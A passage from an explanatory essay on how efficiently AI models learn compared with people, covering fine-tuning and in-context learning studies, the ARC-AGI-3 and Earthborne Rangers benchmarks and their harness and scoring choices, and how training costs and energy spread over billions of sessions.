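Fine-tuning sometimes works better than in-context learning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) used both methods to teach 18 open models artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for arranging symbols. A model passed if it gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. Fine-tuning beat in-context learning for most models, and every model was almost perfect after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. When the researchers changed some of the rules before the test, the two methods did equally well.

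Ghosh and colleagues attribute some of the earlier disagreement to unequal comparisons. Some studies had fine-tuned for only one epoch, while others had given the two methods different models or numbers of examples. The task also matters, because a model can pass a grammar test by producing more of the same pattern but has to use a fact in a new way to reverse it. The method of counting favours fine-tuning here too, since the models could go through the same strings up to 50 times during fine-tuning, whereas repeating strings in context made results worse.

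The advantage of in-context learning on rankings probably has to be learned too. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers* (2025), small networks trained from scratch could work out how non-adjacent items in a ranking compared if they had learned the ranking in their weights. When the ranking was given in the context instead, they could do this only if their training had required it.

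*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) compared small networks of this kind with people. Each trial showed a picture inside a ring of seven pictures and seven digits. The correct digit was always three places clockwise from the matching picture, but nobody told the participants this. They could discover the rule or memorise a digit for each picture.

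People and the networks responded to the training material in much the same way. When every trial used a new picture, people scored 86% on unfamiliar pictures and the networks were nearly perfect. When a few pictures kept recurring, both memorised the digits and did badly on unfamiliar pictures. But people had 150 practice trials, while the networks had 640,000 (5,000 steps of 128), about 4,300 times as many, though the networks may have learned the rule well before the end. The networks also started from random weights, while the people already knew about pictures, digits and clocks.

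The order of the lessons mattered only for people. They discovered the rule more often when the varied pictures came first, and could still memorise the repeated ones afterwards. The networks largely forgot their first strategy while learning the second. This may partly explain why sorting the training text has helped so little in the BabyLM contests.

### Which way of learning to compare with a person's

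Ghosh and colleagues liken fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. Fine-tuning therefore seems the natural comparison for Han and McClelland's participants, who sat a closed-book exam. But they took it minutes after the lesson, and nobody checked what they remembered a week later, so the experiment can't show whether they had learned the ranking long-term or were holding it in mind for the session.

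Han and McClelland think people do something in between. Human working memory is far too small to hold 50 statements word for word, but people can retrieve a few relevant memories and reason about them, much as a model reasons about text in its context. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument from experiments on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but went straight to the right place when they later needed one or the other. In this account, models mostly store what helps with the current task, which may be one reason they need more data.

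In the experiments, a model could use a training example in new ways when the original was put back into its context. Retrieving examples like this would combine the lasting storage of weights or notes with the flexibility of in-context learning. But the experiments used an "oracle" that always supplied a relevant example. A person has to find the right memory without that help, and a working system would too.

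## Unfamiliar games played by people and models under similar rules

Charlie O'Neill, who leads Base Labs at the AI company Baseten, accepts Patel's million-fold figure but says it measures "the wrong loop". In his June 2026 reply, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, he calls training "grotesque" because it takes gigawatts of power and a thousand rollouts per task to teach one skill. But he argues that an educated adult's learning should be compared with how a finished model learns new tasks, rather than with the model's training.

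An anonymous reader made a similar argument under *The sample efficiency black hole*, an online discussion of Patel's essay. The reader thinks in-context learning is the direct equivalent of human sample efficiency, and that models learn new programming languages "just fine" this way. Patel had used programming languages as his example of something pretrained models learn slowly.

O'Neill changes when we start counting data and practice, but doesn't dispute how much text it took to produce the model or answer Patel's point that developers still pay hundreds of experts to teach a trained model one professional skill. Testing O'Neill's argument requires giving people and models the same information about tasks that are new to both, and counting from when they first encounter the task. Two benchmarks from 2026 come close to meeting these conditions. A game takes a person about eight minutes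 in one and tens of hours in the other.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The controls are some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so fast reflexes don't help, unlike in Atari games. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In their prompt, models are told only that they are playing a game, that they should win, and how to send a move. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

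The designers left out clues like the pictures of keys that helped Dubey's players, as well as letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They did rely on more general assumptions, for instance that objects persist, that things fall or bounce, and that some things on the screen pursue goals. People have these assumptions from infancy, but a model must have learned them in training.

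Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the other 110 private, in two sets of 55, and uses one of those sets to test commercial models.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested people at a centre in San Francisco. Its April 2026 report, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, gives 458 participants, while the benchmark's technical paper gives 486. They were members of the public, and nobody told them the games were related to AI. Each person played about nine games in a 90-minute session, with one attempt at each game. They were asked to stop a game after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30. They were paid about $130, plus $5 for every game they completed.

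About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person could solve them all. People completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and the private games are harder. All ten people who tried one public game completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

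### How the scoring works

The score for a level compares the model's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

Because the ratio of baseline actions to model actions is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. A model that beats the baseline can get at most 115% for a level. A game's score is an average of its level scores weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. To save money, the foundation stops a model when it has taken five times the baseline number of actions on a level.

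Here is an invented game with five levels.

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | stopped at 250 | 0 | 5 |

The model's score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.64 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 = 47%,

even though it finished four levels out of five.

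The baseline was originally the second-best person on each level. In at least one level, however, an early choice that was pure luck could stop a player from matching the best scores, however well they played afterwards. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median person among those who finished the level, or the slower of the middle two if the number of finishers was even. If only two people finished a level, the old and new baselines are the same person. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would lower a strong overall result by less. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

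### Scores from March to November 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the launch in March, scored 0.5%. A model would get about that score if it finished only the first of six levels in every game and took three times as many actions as people. The early models' low scores therefore came mainly from failing to work out the games at all, rather than from learning them slowly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
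|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Around 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

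ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information from one move to the next. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, so their scores may be slightly too low. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the next big jump came from Opus 5, which solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people.

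A larger change concerned the harness, the software that shows a model the screen and passes on its moves. In the official harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to this. One setting preserves the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue. In one public game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

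ARC Prize now reports results from the standard harness and from one that uses the model provider's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score and the total cost of each run at different settings for how much the model reasons before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
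|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With the provider's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level, so it needed about half as much experience with the game as the median person who finished. This surprised the foundation, which had expected models to still need many more actions than people even after they could complete the games. Instead, the leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

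ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness. The score listed for GPT-6 is the one it got with the provider's harness, so the later scores of 97% and above probably also come from runs with the provider's harness. GPT-6.2's 100% means it finished every level, though it could have been less efficient than the baseline on a few levels if it made up for it on others.

Some recent models are still very bad at these games. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October, scored 2.8%. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.6% in November, but it got 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's original set of puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. O'Neill's argument therefore needs the qualification that pretraining on a huge amount of text doesn't by itself produce a model that learns new games quickly. The models that do learn them quickly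 are the strongest ones of late 2026.

### What the count of actions leaves out

Because only moves count, Astra could reason freely between them. It developed a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned to make. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then added programs to handle combat and moving guards. A player who can try out a plan on an accurate model of the game needs few real moves. The Atari programs also used imagined practice to reduce the amount of real play they needed, but Astra had to build its model within a single attempt.

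People can plan ahead too, but they had a time limit and earned money for completing games, not for saving moves, so pressing a key to see what happened was often sensible. Astra probably used fewer actions partly because it planned more before acting. Its advantage would probably shrink if people had an hour per game and a bonus for using few moves, but the size of that change can't be estimated from the foundation's data.

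The model is also more expensive. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 per game, against about $12.78 for a person's attempt. People succeeded in 42% of their attempts at the public games. At that rate, a completed game costs about $30 in fees plus the $5 bonus, so Astra was roughly ten times as expensive. The private games are harder for people, which would narrow the gap somewhat. In the provider's harness, more reasoning reduced Astra's bill, from $23,457 with none to $17,332 with the maximum.

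The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes two tests. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still eight times Sol's score, so the harness doesn't account for most of the improvement in the official number. But Astra scored far higher in the provider's harness with no reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

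The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human participants could remember their earlier moves, while the standard harness clears a model's memory after each move and gives it only its own notes. The standard harness is still useful for comparing different companies' models under identical conditions and for testing how well a model decides what to write down.

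The choice of baseline makes people look better than they were. Someone who got stuck on level 3 has no effect on the baseline for level 3 or any later level, so the final levels compare a model with the median of the few people who completed them. Astra's advantage over a typical participant would be larger than its advantage over this baseline. With so few finishers, the baseline can also depend on one person's luck. People also benefited because the foundation dropped or revised games that they found too hard, and because someone on their ninth game of the session had already practiced on eight others.

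Practice on similar games during training could have helped the models. The ARC Prize Foundation believes similar practice helped models on its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of them, the model used the correct code for turning numbers into colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful because a company would have to prepare for rules it had never seen. But outsiders don't know how many games of this general kind the newest models trained on, and the count of actions doesn't include any of that training.

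Despite these caveats, the best trained models need no more experience than people do on short, unfamiliar games, and usually less. The foundation stresses that the games are small and predictable, with fixed goals, and it doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence.

### Ten playthroughs of a board game

In the board game Earthborne Rangers, the player chooses a deck of cards, then explores a wilderness while managing fatigue, injuries and travel. The research group Epoch AI uses the game in a benchmark, described in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Epoch chose the game because few people know it, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well, and because it requires little spatial reasoning.

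One playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story and takes an experienced person two to four hours. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives, but has to discover what they are. Each model plays ten times. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and the model's result is the better of the last two. The model has the full rules and can look up cards. When the conversation reaches a set length (250,000 tokens for most models), compaction replaces it with a shorter version. This happens several times in every playthrough, so specific details are only sure to survive if the model writes them in its notes.

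Epoch also recruited 15 people through the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks. They played a text version of the game for up to 60 hours and earned $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. They could stop early if they declared in advance that their next two playthroughs would count. Two dropped out, and Epoch excluded their results. Participants varied in their experience with games in general and with this one. The group is small and unrepresentative, but its playing conditions were unusually close to the models'.

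A good final result doesn't show that a player has learned anything, since a strong planner might do well from the start. Epoch therefore gives models a separate test with only two playthroughs and tells them to score as high as possible immediately:

learning score = (best of the last two playthroughs out of ten) − (best of two with no practice)

If a model achieves 12 objectives after ten playthroughs and 9 in the short test, its learning score is 3. Another model that achieves 14 in both plays better but has a learning score of zero.

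Epoch can't make a person forget the game and start again, so it compares people's last two playthroughs with their first two. This could exaggerate how much they learned, because they knew the early playthroughs wouldn't count and might have used them to explore. Epoch checked the records and found that people had tried in earnest from the beginning. Still, the learning scores for people and models are measured differently, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a reliable ratio.

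In early results, models' scores stayed roughly flat over ten playthroughs and well below an expert's, even though the models had the rules and a place to keep notes. In July 2026, their learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero.

GPT-6 Astra then scored above the median person on average, and some leading models have occasionally matched the best people. Part of Astra's initial jump came from one card, which let it avoid much of the difficulty of managing fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the card in the same way, while earlier models had played it without taking full advantage of it. Epoch banned the card in September to measure learning across the whole game, and Astra's published score comes from the version without it. All the people had played before the ban, so the current comparison is slightly unfair to the models.

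Learning scores have also improved. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had achieved five more of the 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three. Five is a substantial gain from eight extra playthroughs, which would take an experienced person 16 to 32 hours. But the best result from one version of an experiment may include some luck, and Epoch describes the general improvement in learning as modest.

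### The audit

Epoch hired Generality Labs to review the benchmark in July 2026. The auditors thought it was very well constructed as a game but were less sure that it measured learning properly. They found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of strategies. They suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction, and giving them many more playthroughs.

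Epoch accepted that its set-up probably underestimates what models can learn, but rejected most of the proposed changes. It regards keeping useful notes without reminders as part of the ability being tested. It had already tried 18 playthroughs and stopped because the extra ones made little difference. The auditors also wanted to isolate the effect of notes and compaction. The test with only two playthroughs partly does this, since a model in a short run has less to write down and less to lose in compaction.

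Memory settings can affect scores as much as practice does. When Epoch raised the compaction threshold from 250,000 tokens to about 90% of each model's context window, GPT-5.5's score fell by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5's rose by 11.9 points. These differences are as large as most models' learning scores, so a small gain or a flat result in this benchmark could reflect the software around a model as well as its ability to learn.

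Epoch is probably right to test models as customers will use them. But the auditors' complaint matters more when models are compared with people. People don't need a reminder that they are about to lose part of their memory, because they don't lose it all at once.

### What remains when a session ends

The evidence for fast learning within a short game is much stronger than the evidence for learning over many hours. ARC-AGI-3 has 55 private test games with different rules, and models from three companies have scored above 97%. EBR-bench has one game, 13 people and typically five runs per model. Models seem to learn very efficiently from experience that is still in their context, but in both short and long games they appear to be worse at choosing what they will need later. Astra lost more than a third of its score on short games when it could keep only its own notes, and a long board game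 forces every model to decide repeatedly what to keep.

Models lose whatever they don't save when a session ends. In ARC-AGI-3, even saved notes last for only one game, so Astra began its last game with no notes or memory from the other 54. The human participants could get better at this kind of puzzle during their session, and they kept that experience afterward.

Patel has compared learning through notes to teaching the saxophone to a series of students (*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*). Each student makes one attempt and leaves after the first mistake, and the next has to play from written instructions about what went wrong. Patel says this wouldn't work however good the instructions were. EBR-bench is close to a real version of that experiment, and in 2026 the notes began to help. But advice such as which cards to put in a deck is easy to write down. The analogy is more convincing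 for skills that people can't put into words, which neither benchmark tests.

Developers could instead train a model's weights on the experience, but Han and McClelland's models learned more slowly that way and could do less with what they learned.

O'Neill recognised this problem in January 2026, five months before his reply to Patel, when he wrote that "Modern LLMs are amnesiacs" (*Lessons from Charlie O'Neill*). He thinks remembering takes more resources as the range of material grows, so he expects companies to use many specialised models. Baseten's *Research* lists work he and two colleagues published in April on compressing a model's context, and describes this kind of intermediate memory as a prerequisite for continual learning. His comparison between a trained model and an educated adult therefore works well for an afternoon's work, but less well for a year in the same job, because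 the adult keeps learning every week while the model still depends on what someone has saved for it.

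## One training run spread over billions of sessions

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that developers can afford to be "ludicrously inefficient" because they spread the cost of training over every later use of the model. He imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub, the main website for sharing software, before becoming a competent programmer. That person would reach retirement age with most of the code still unread. Even someone who finished could work on only one project at a time, whereas a model can be trained on the code once and then used by everybody.

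The saving comes from a simple division:

cost per session = F ÷ N + c

The average cost per session is F/N + c, where F is everything the developer spent to produce the model, N is the number of sessions the model handles before it is replaced, and c is the cost of running one session. As N grows, F/N shrinks towards zero and the average cost approaches c.

### What belongs in the cost of training

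The obvious part of F is the final training run, which produces the model that the company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, price a run like this:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume that the Nvidia chips they consider have a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of that speed (the utilisation), and that each chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour therefore takes 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. Across their full ranges, the cost runs from $120 million to $560 million.

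Final training runs of released models account for a minority of what AI companies spend on computing for research and development. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on such computing in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of it paid for final runs. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The share for final runs was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a big training run does, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

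F should also include the examples and marking criteria that developers buy from experts. Patel's figure of billions of dollars a year covers the whole industry, and it isn't clear how much of that any one model needs. The table below assumes $500 million, along with the $225 million run and OpenAI's 9.6% share.

| Costs included | Total | Per session, 100 million sessions | Per session, 1 billion | Per session, 10 billion |
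|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $225 million | $2.25 | $0.23 | $0.02 |
| All research computing | $2.3 billion | $23 | $2.34 | $0.23 |
| Research computing and expert data | $2.8 billion | $28 | $2.84 | $0.28 |

Salaries would add a good deal. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion in 2025 on staff and everything else besides computing.

The number of sessions is the least certain input. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous compilation of figures about Anthropic, gives a third-party estimate of 613.7 million visits to the Claude website in March 2026, or 7.4 billion a year at that rate. This leaves out the phone app and any use through other companies' software, and one visit can include several conversations, so 10 billion sessions is plausible for a popular model, but only as an order of magnitude.

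Halving the amount of pretraining text would halve the cost of the final run. Over 10 billion sessions, that would save about one cent a session, so the developer would have little financial reason to care how much text the model reads, provided the text exists. Over 100 million sessions, the same reduction would save more than a dollar a session.

### What the companies' accounts show

Comparing the cost of learning with the cost of running a model doesn't require a session count. The learning cost per session (F ÷ N) divided by the running cost per session (c) equals total spending on learning divided by total spending on running, because N cancels. Epoch AI's breakdown relies on press reports for Anthropic and stock-exchange documents for the other two companies. It gives these ratios for computing costs.

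| Company and period | Research and development | Running the models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 |

So even Anthropic spent about one and a half times as much on training models as on running them, and that ratio doesn't depend on how a session is defined. These ratios are too high for any single model, because a fast-growing company pays this year to train models that most of its customers will use next year.

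Later figures fit that explanation. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The amount rose to just under 60 cents in the third quarter, based on spending of nearly $10 billion (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*) and revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

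Patel says that developers can be this inefficient and "still be wildly in the green", but Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Revenue still covered nearly all of the company's running costs and research on future models in that period. That is a good sign for amortisation, but research spending keeps growing. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget according to Epoch AI.

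### Dividing the data by its uses

The same division works for data. If a model trains on 30 trillion tokens and handles 10 billion sessions, that is 3,000 tokens, or about 2,250 words, of training data per session. A person who takes in 200 million words by adulthood and then works for 80,000 hours (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years) has taken in 2,500 words per working hour. The model's training set is more than 100,000 times as large as the person's total, yet the number of words per session is almost the same as the number per working hour.

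The match is a coincidence, since the model's figure would be 30,000 tokens with 1 billion sessions and 300 with 100 billion. A session can also be anything from a single question about a recipe to a whole day of programming, so it isn't equivalent to an hour of work.

A deeper problem with using data per session to measure sample efficiency is that N, the number of sessions, has nothing to do with learning. If a company cuts its price and usage doubles, the data per session halves, but the weights are the same and the model learned no faster. Similarly, a surgeon who works for 20 years didn't learn surgery half as efficiently as one with the same training who works for 40.

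Dividing the training data by the number of sessions shows whether the training was worthwhile. It can't predict how much data the model will need for its next skill, which depends on the learning method and what the model already knows. Anyone estimating that has to use the full 30 trillion tokens or, better, the additional data needed for the new skill.

### What it costs to educate a person

If the model's cost includes failed runs and experiments, the human cost should include upbringing and schooling. American public schools spent about $16,500 per pupil in the 2023 financial year, according to the US Census Bureau, or roughly $215,000 over 13 years. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income couple would spend about $234,000 on raising a child born in 2015 to the age of 17. The total is about $450,000, or $5.60 per hour over 80,000 working hours. This excludes university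 and the value of the parents' time. The $2.8 billion model in the table cost as much as raising and schooling about 6,300 people.

Some jobs need far more training, so the cost of education doesn't end at 18. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, which the public subsidises because residents lose money for their hospitals. In many other jobs, he says, a new employee isn't profitable for years. He also quotes an estimate by Claude, which he finds reasonable, that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, with a little under half of the learning on the job. That would be 40,000 hours of learning over an 80,000-hour career, though this is only a model's guess.

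Trainees who drop out are the human equivalent of failed training runs. If a third of trainees drop out, the total training per qualified worker is 50% more than the length of the course suggests.

One person's learning can also benefit many others. A teacher who takes 25 new pupils a year for 30 years uses one training course to teach 750 pupils, and a textbook author's work can serve a hundred thousand readers. But every pupil still has to do the reading and the exercises. Training a thousand nurses takes about a thousand times as many hours of study as training one, whereas a developer can run a thousand copies of a model without training it again. When a nurse retires, the nurse's skill is also lost, apart from whatever colleagues have picked up.

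It's debatable whether childhood should count as part of the training for a job. Parents don't raise children to supply employers, and a child gets much more from growing up than the ability to earn a wage. A hospital deciding whether to hire someone considers only the training that person still needs. Similarly, a company that already has a model would count only the further training needed to add a skill.

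### Energy for a person and for a model

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known comparison of this kind in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during the week of the India AI Impact Summit. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He mentioned 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time. He thought it unfair to compare the electricity used to train a model with the energy a person uses for a single task, according to The Manila Times' *Altman defends artificial intelligence energy use compared to human training* (2026).

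He is right on the narrow point that a comparison should either include the learning on both sides or leave it out on both. But including it doesn't make the two energy totals similar. Someone who eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day gets 17 megawatt-hours of food energy in 20 years. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 1.2 kilowatts, the 112 million chip-hours in the earlier example use 135,000 megawatt-hours, about as much energy as 8,000 people get from food in 20 years.

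The ratio shrinks if the human side includes housing, transport and all other energy use. An average American accounts for roughly 80 megawatt-hours of energy a year, or 1,600 over 20 years, so the training run equals about 85 people. This comparison mixes fuel with electricity, which somewhat understates the model's relative energy use. Including the experiments behind the final run could raise either ratio about tenfold.

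The final run takes 13.5 watt-hours a session when spread over 10 billion sessions. The person's 17 megawatt-hours of food comes to about 210 watt-hours for each working hour. This comparison needs the same caution as the one for data, because a session isn't an hour and nobody knows the number of sessions.

In a longer quotation given by Gizmodo, Altman also wanted to count the evolution of the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived. This doesn't help his case, because any energy that went into human evolution and culture should also be counted for models, which learned from text that some of those people wrote.

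*Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes criticism of the remarks from industry leaders and sustainability advocates. Gizmodo granted that humans and civilisation have used a great deal of energy, but noted that people online reacted coldly to comparing all of that with a young industry's models. A practical objection is that people already exist and will eat whether or not a company trains a model, so for a power grid or the climate, the training run is extra demand.

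### When few sessions share the cost

The data and practice used in training can be spread over many sessions only if what the model learned stays useful in them. Some learning lasts for only one session. Patel describes writing an essay with a model whose suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs. After he rewrote each one and told the model what was wrong, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. He has also seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, undo a hard-won improvement after summarising a long conversation, because the summary left out the reason for it.

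This adds a term to the formula:

cost per session = F ÷ N + c + t

Here t is the value of the time a user spends teaching the model things it won't remember. It doesn't shrink as N grows, because users have to repeat the teaching in every session. With an employee, t is large in the first month and small after a year. Mowshowitz thinks users can avoid much of it with models too. Patel could save edited paragraphs and give them to the model at the start of each session, and a programmer could record the reason for an improvement in a comment next to the code. That replaces t with a smaller addition to c, since the model has to read the notes every time, but somebody has to know what is worth writing down.

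Models are also replaced quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. If the $2.8 billion model could have handled 10 billion sessions at an even rate over two years but is replaced after six months, it handles only 2.5 billion, and the cost of learning rises from 28 cents a session to $1.14. The higher figure overstates the cost, because the developer loses mainly the final run and can reuse the expert data and the lessons from the experiments for the next model.

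Competitors shorten the period in which a developer can earn its money back. Epoch AI expects abilities that appear in the leading models to be widely available in less than a year. Patel thinks rivals catch up quickly because they can train on a leading model's answers (distillation). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Nolan reports that discounts and the price cuts that came with new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Distillation spreads what the original model learned over even more sessions, but the company that paid for the training doesn't get the revenue from them.

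### The break-even point for a niche skill

Patel thinks amortisation works well for the common tasks of programmers, analysts and accountants, because many customers need them. Rare tasks are harder cases, and a made-up example shows how rare a task has to be before amortisation stops working well.

Suppose a developer wants to teach a model to write an unusual kind of insurance report. Two hundred experts spend 50 hours each on examples and marking criteria, at $100 an hour, which costs $1 million. Training and testing cost another $200,000. A human specialist would need a week of instruction, worth $2,400, and would then cost $60 a report. The model costs $5 a report to run, plus $15 for a person to check the result. The two cost the same after

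N* = (cost of teaching the model − cost of teaching the person) ÷ (person's cost per report − model's cost per report)

N* = ($1,200,000 − $2,400) ÷ ($60 − $20) ≈ 30,000 reports.

If insurers worldwide need 10 million of these reports a year, teaching the model costs 12 cents a report in the first year and pays for itself in about a day. A single firm that writes 500 reports a year would need 60 years to recover the cost. If the rules also change every two years, the firm can spread the cost over only 1,000 reports, so it shouldn't pay more than $42,400 to teach the model, about 1/28 of the assumed price.

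The break-even number is almost proportional to the cost of teaching, so sample efficiency matters more for a rare skill like this one than for a common one. A model that needed a tenth of the examples, at a tenth of the training cost, would break even after about 3,000 reports. Such an improvement may barely change the price of an ordinary session, but it would make many rarer skills worth teaching.

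Mowshowitz is more hopeful about specialised models. He argues that a firm could train one narrowly and have it refer unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, as a junior employee would. But he thinks most firms are right not to do this yet, since a better general model will probably arrive soon. This resembles the two-year rule change, except that the AI company changes the model instead of a regulator changing the rules.

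### Training on use

A developer can also train a model on its own sessions, so that each session uses what the model has already learned and supplies data for further training. In September 2025, the company behind the coding tool Cursor described doing this with the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The company released new versions throughout the day and rewarded the model when users accepted a suggestion. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Waymo can similarly apply what it learns from one taxi's mistake to all its taxis.

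Both companies can learn from an enormous amount of use. Cursor's model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and users accepted or rejected each suggestion within seconds. Small amounts of experience are harder to learn from. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, updating the model's weights added little to what it had gained in context.

In *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario published in 2025, developers add a round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, partly on data from real work. In a reply to Patel that Mowshowitz reprints, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks people learn at work in a way that resembles reinforcement learning, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each event, but Greenblatt sees both as differences of degree that are getting smaller. He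 believes that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would already solve the podcast-editing tasks that frustrated Patel, and that nobody has turned it into an easy-to-use product.

Pooling examples across copies of a model partly makes up for slow learning. If 10,000 copies at different firms each encounter the same odd problem once a year, the developer gets 10,000 examples a year of something an employee might see 40 times in a career. Pooling works less well for knowledge that belongs to one firm, such as which client hates long emails or why the accounts department distrusts a particular spreadsheet. An employee may need to be told these things only once. Copies at other firms have no examples of them, and the firm may not want its own examples in a model that its competitors also use.

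## What the gap has been taken to imply for AI progress

Spreading the cost of training over billions of sessions can make slow learning affordable, but AI may still need a better way to learn if it is to keep improving. Writers who start from the same gap in sample efficiency have made conflicting forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. One expects AGI to run on a gaming computer, another thinks it could be more than a century away, and a third expects it to come from familiar methods and huge amounts of computing power.

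### A better algorithm on modest hardware

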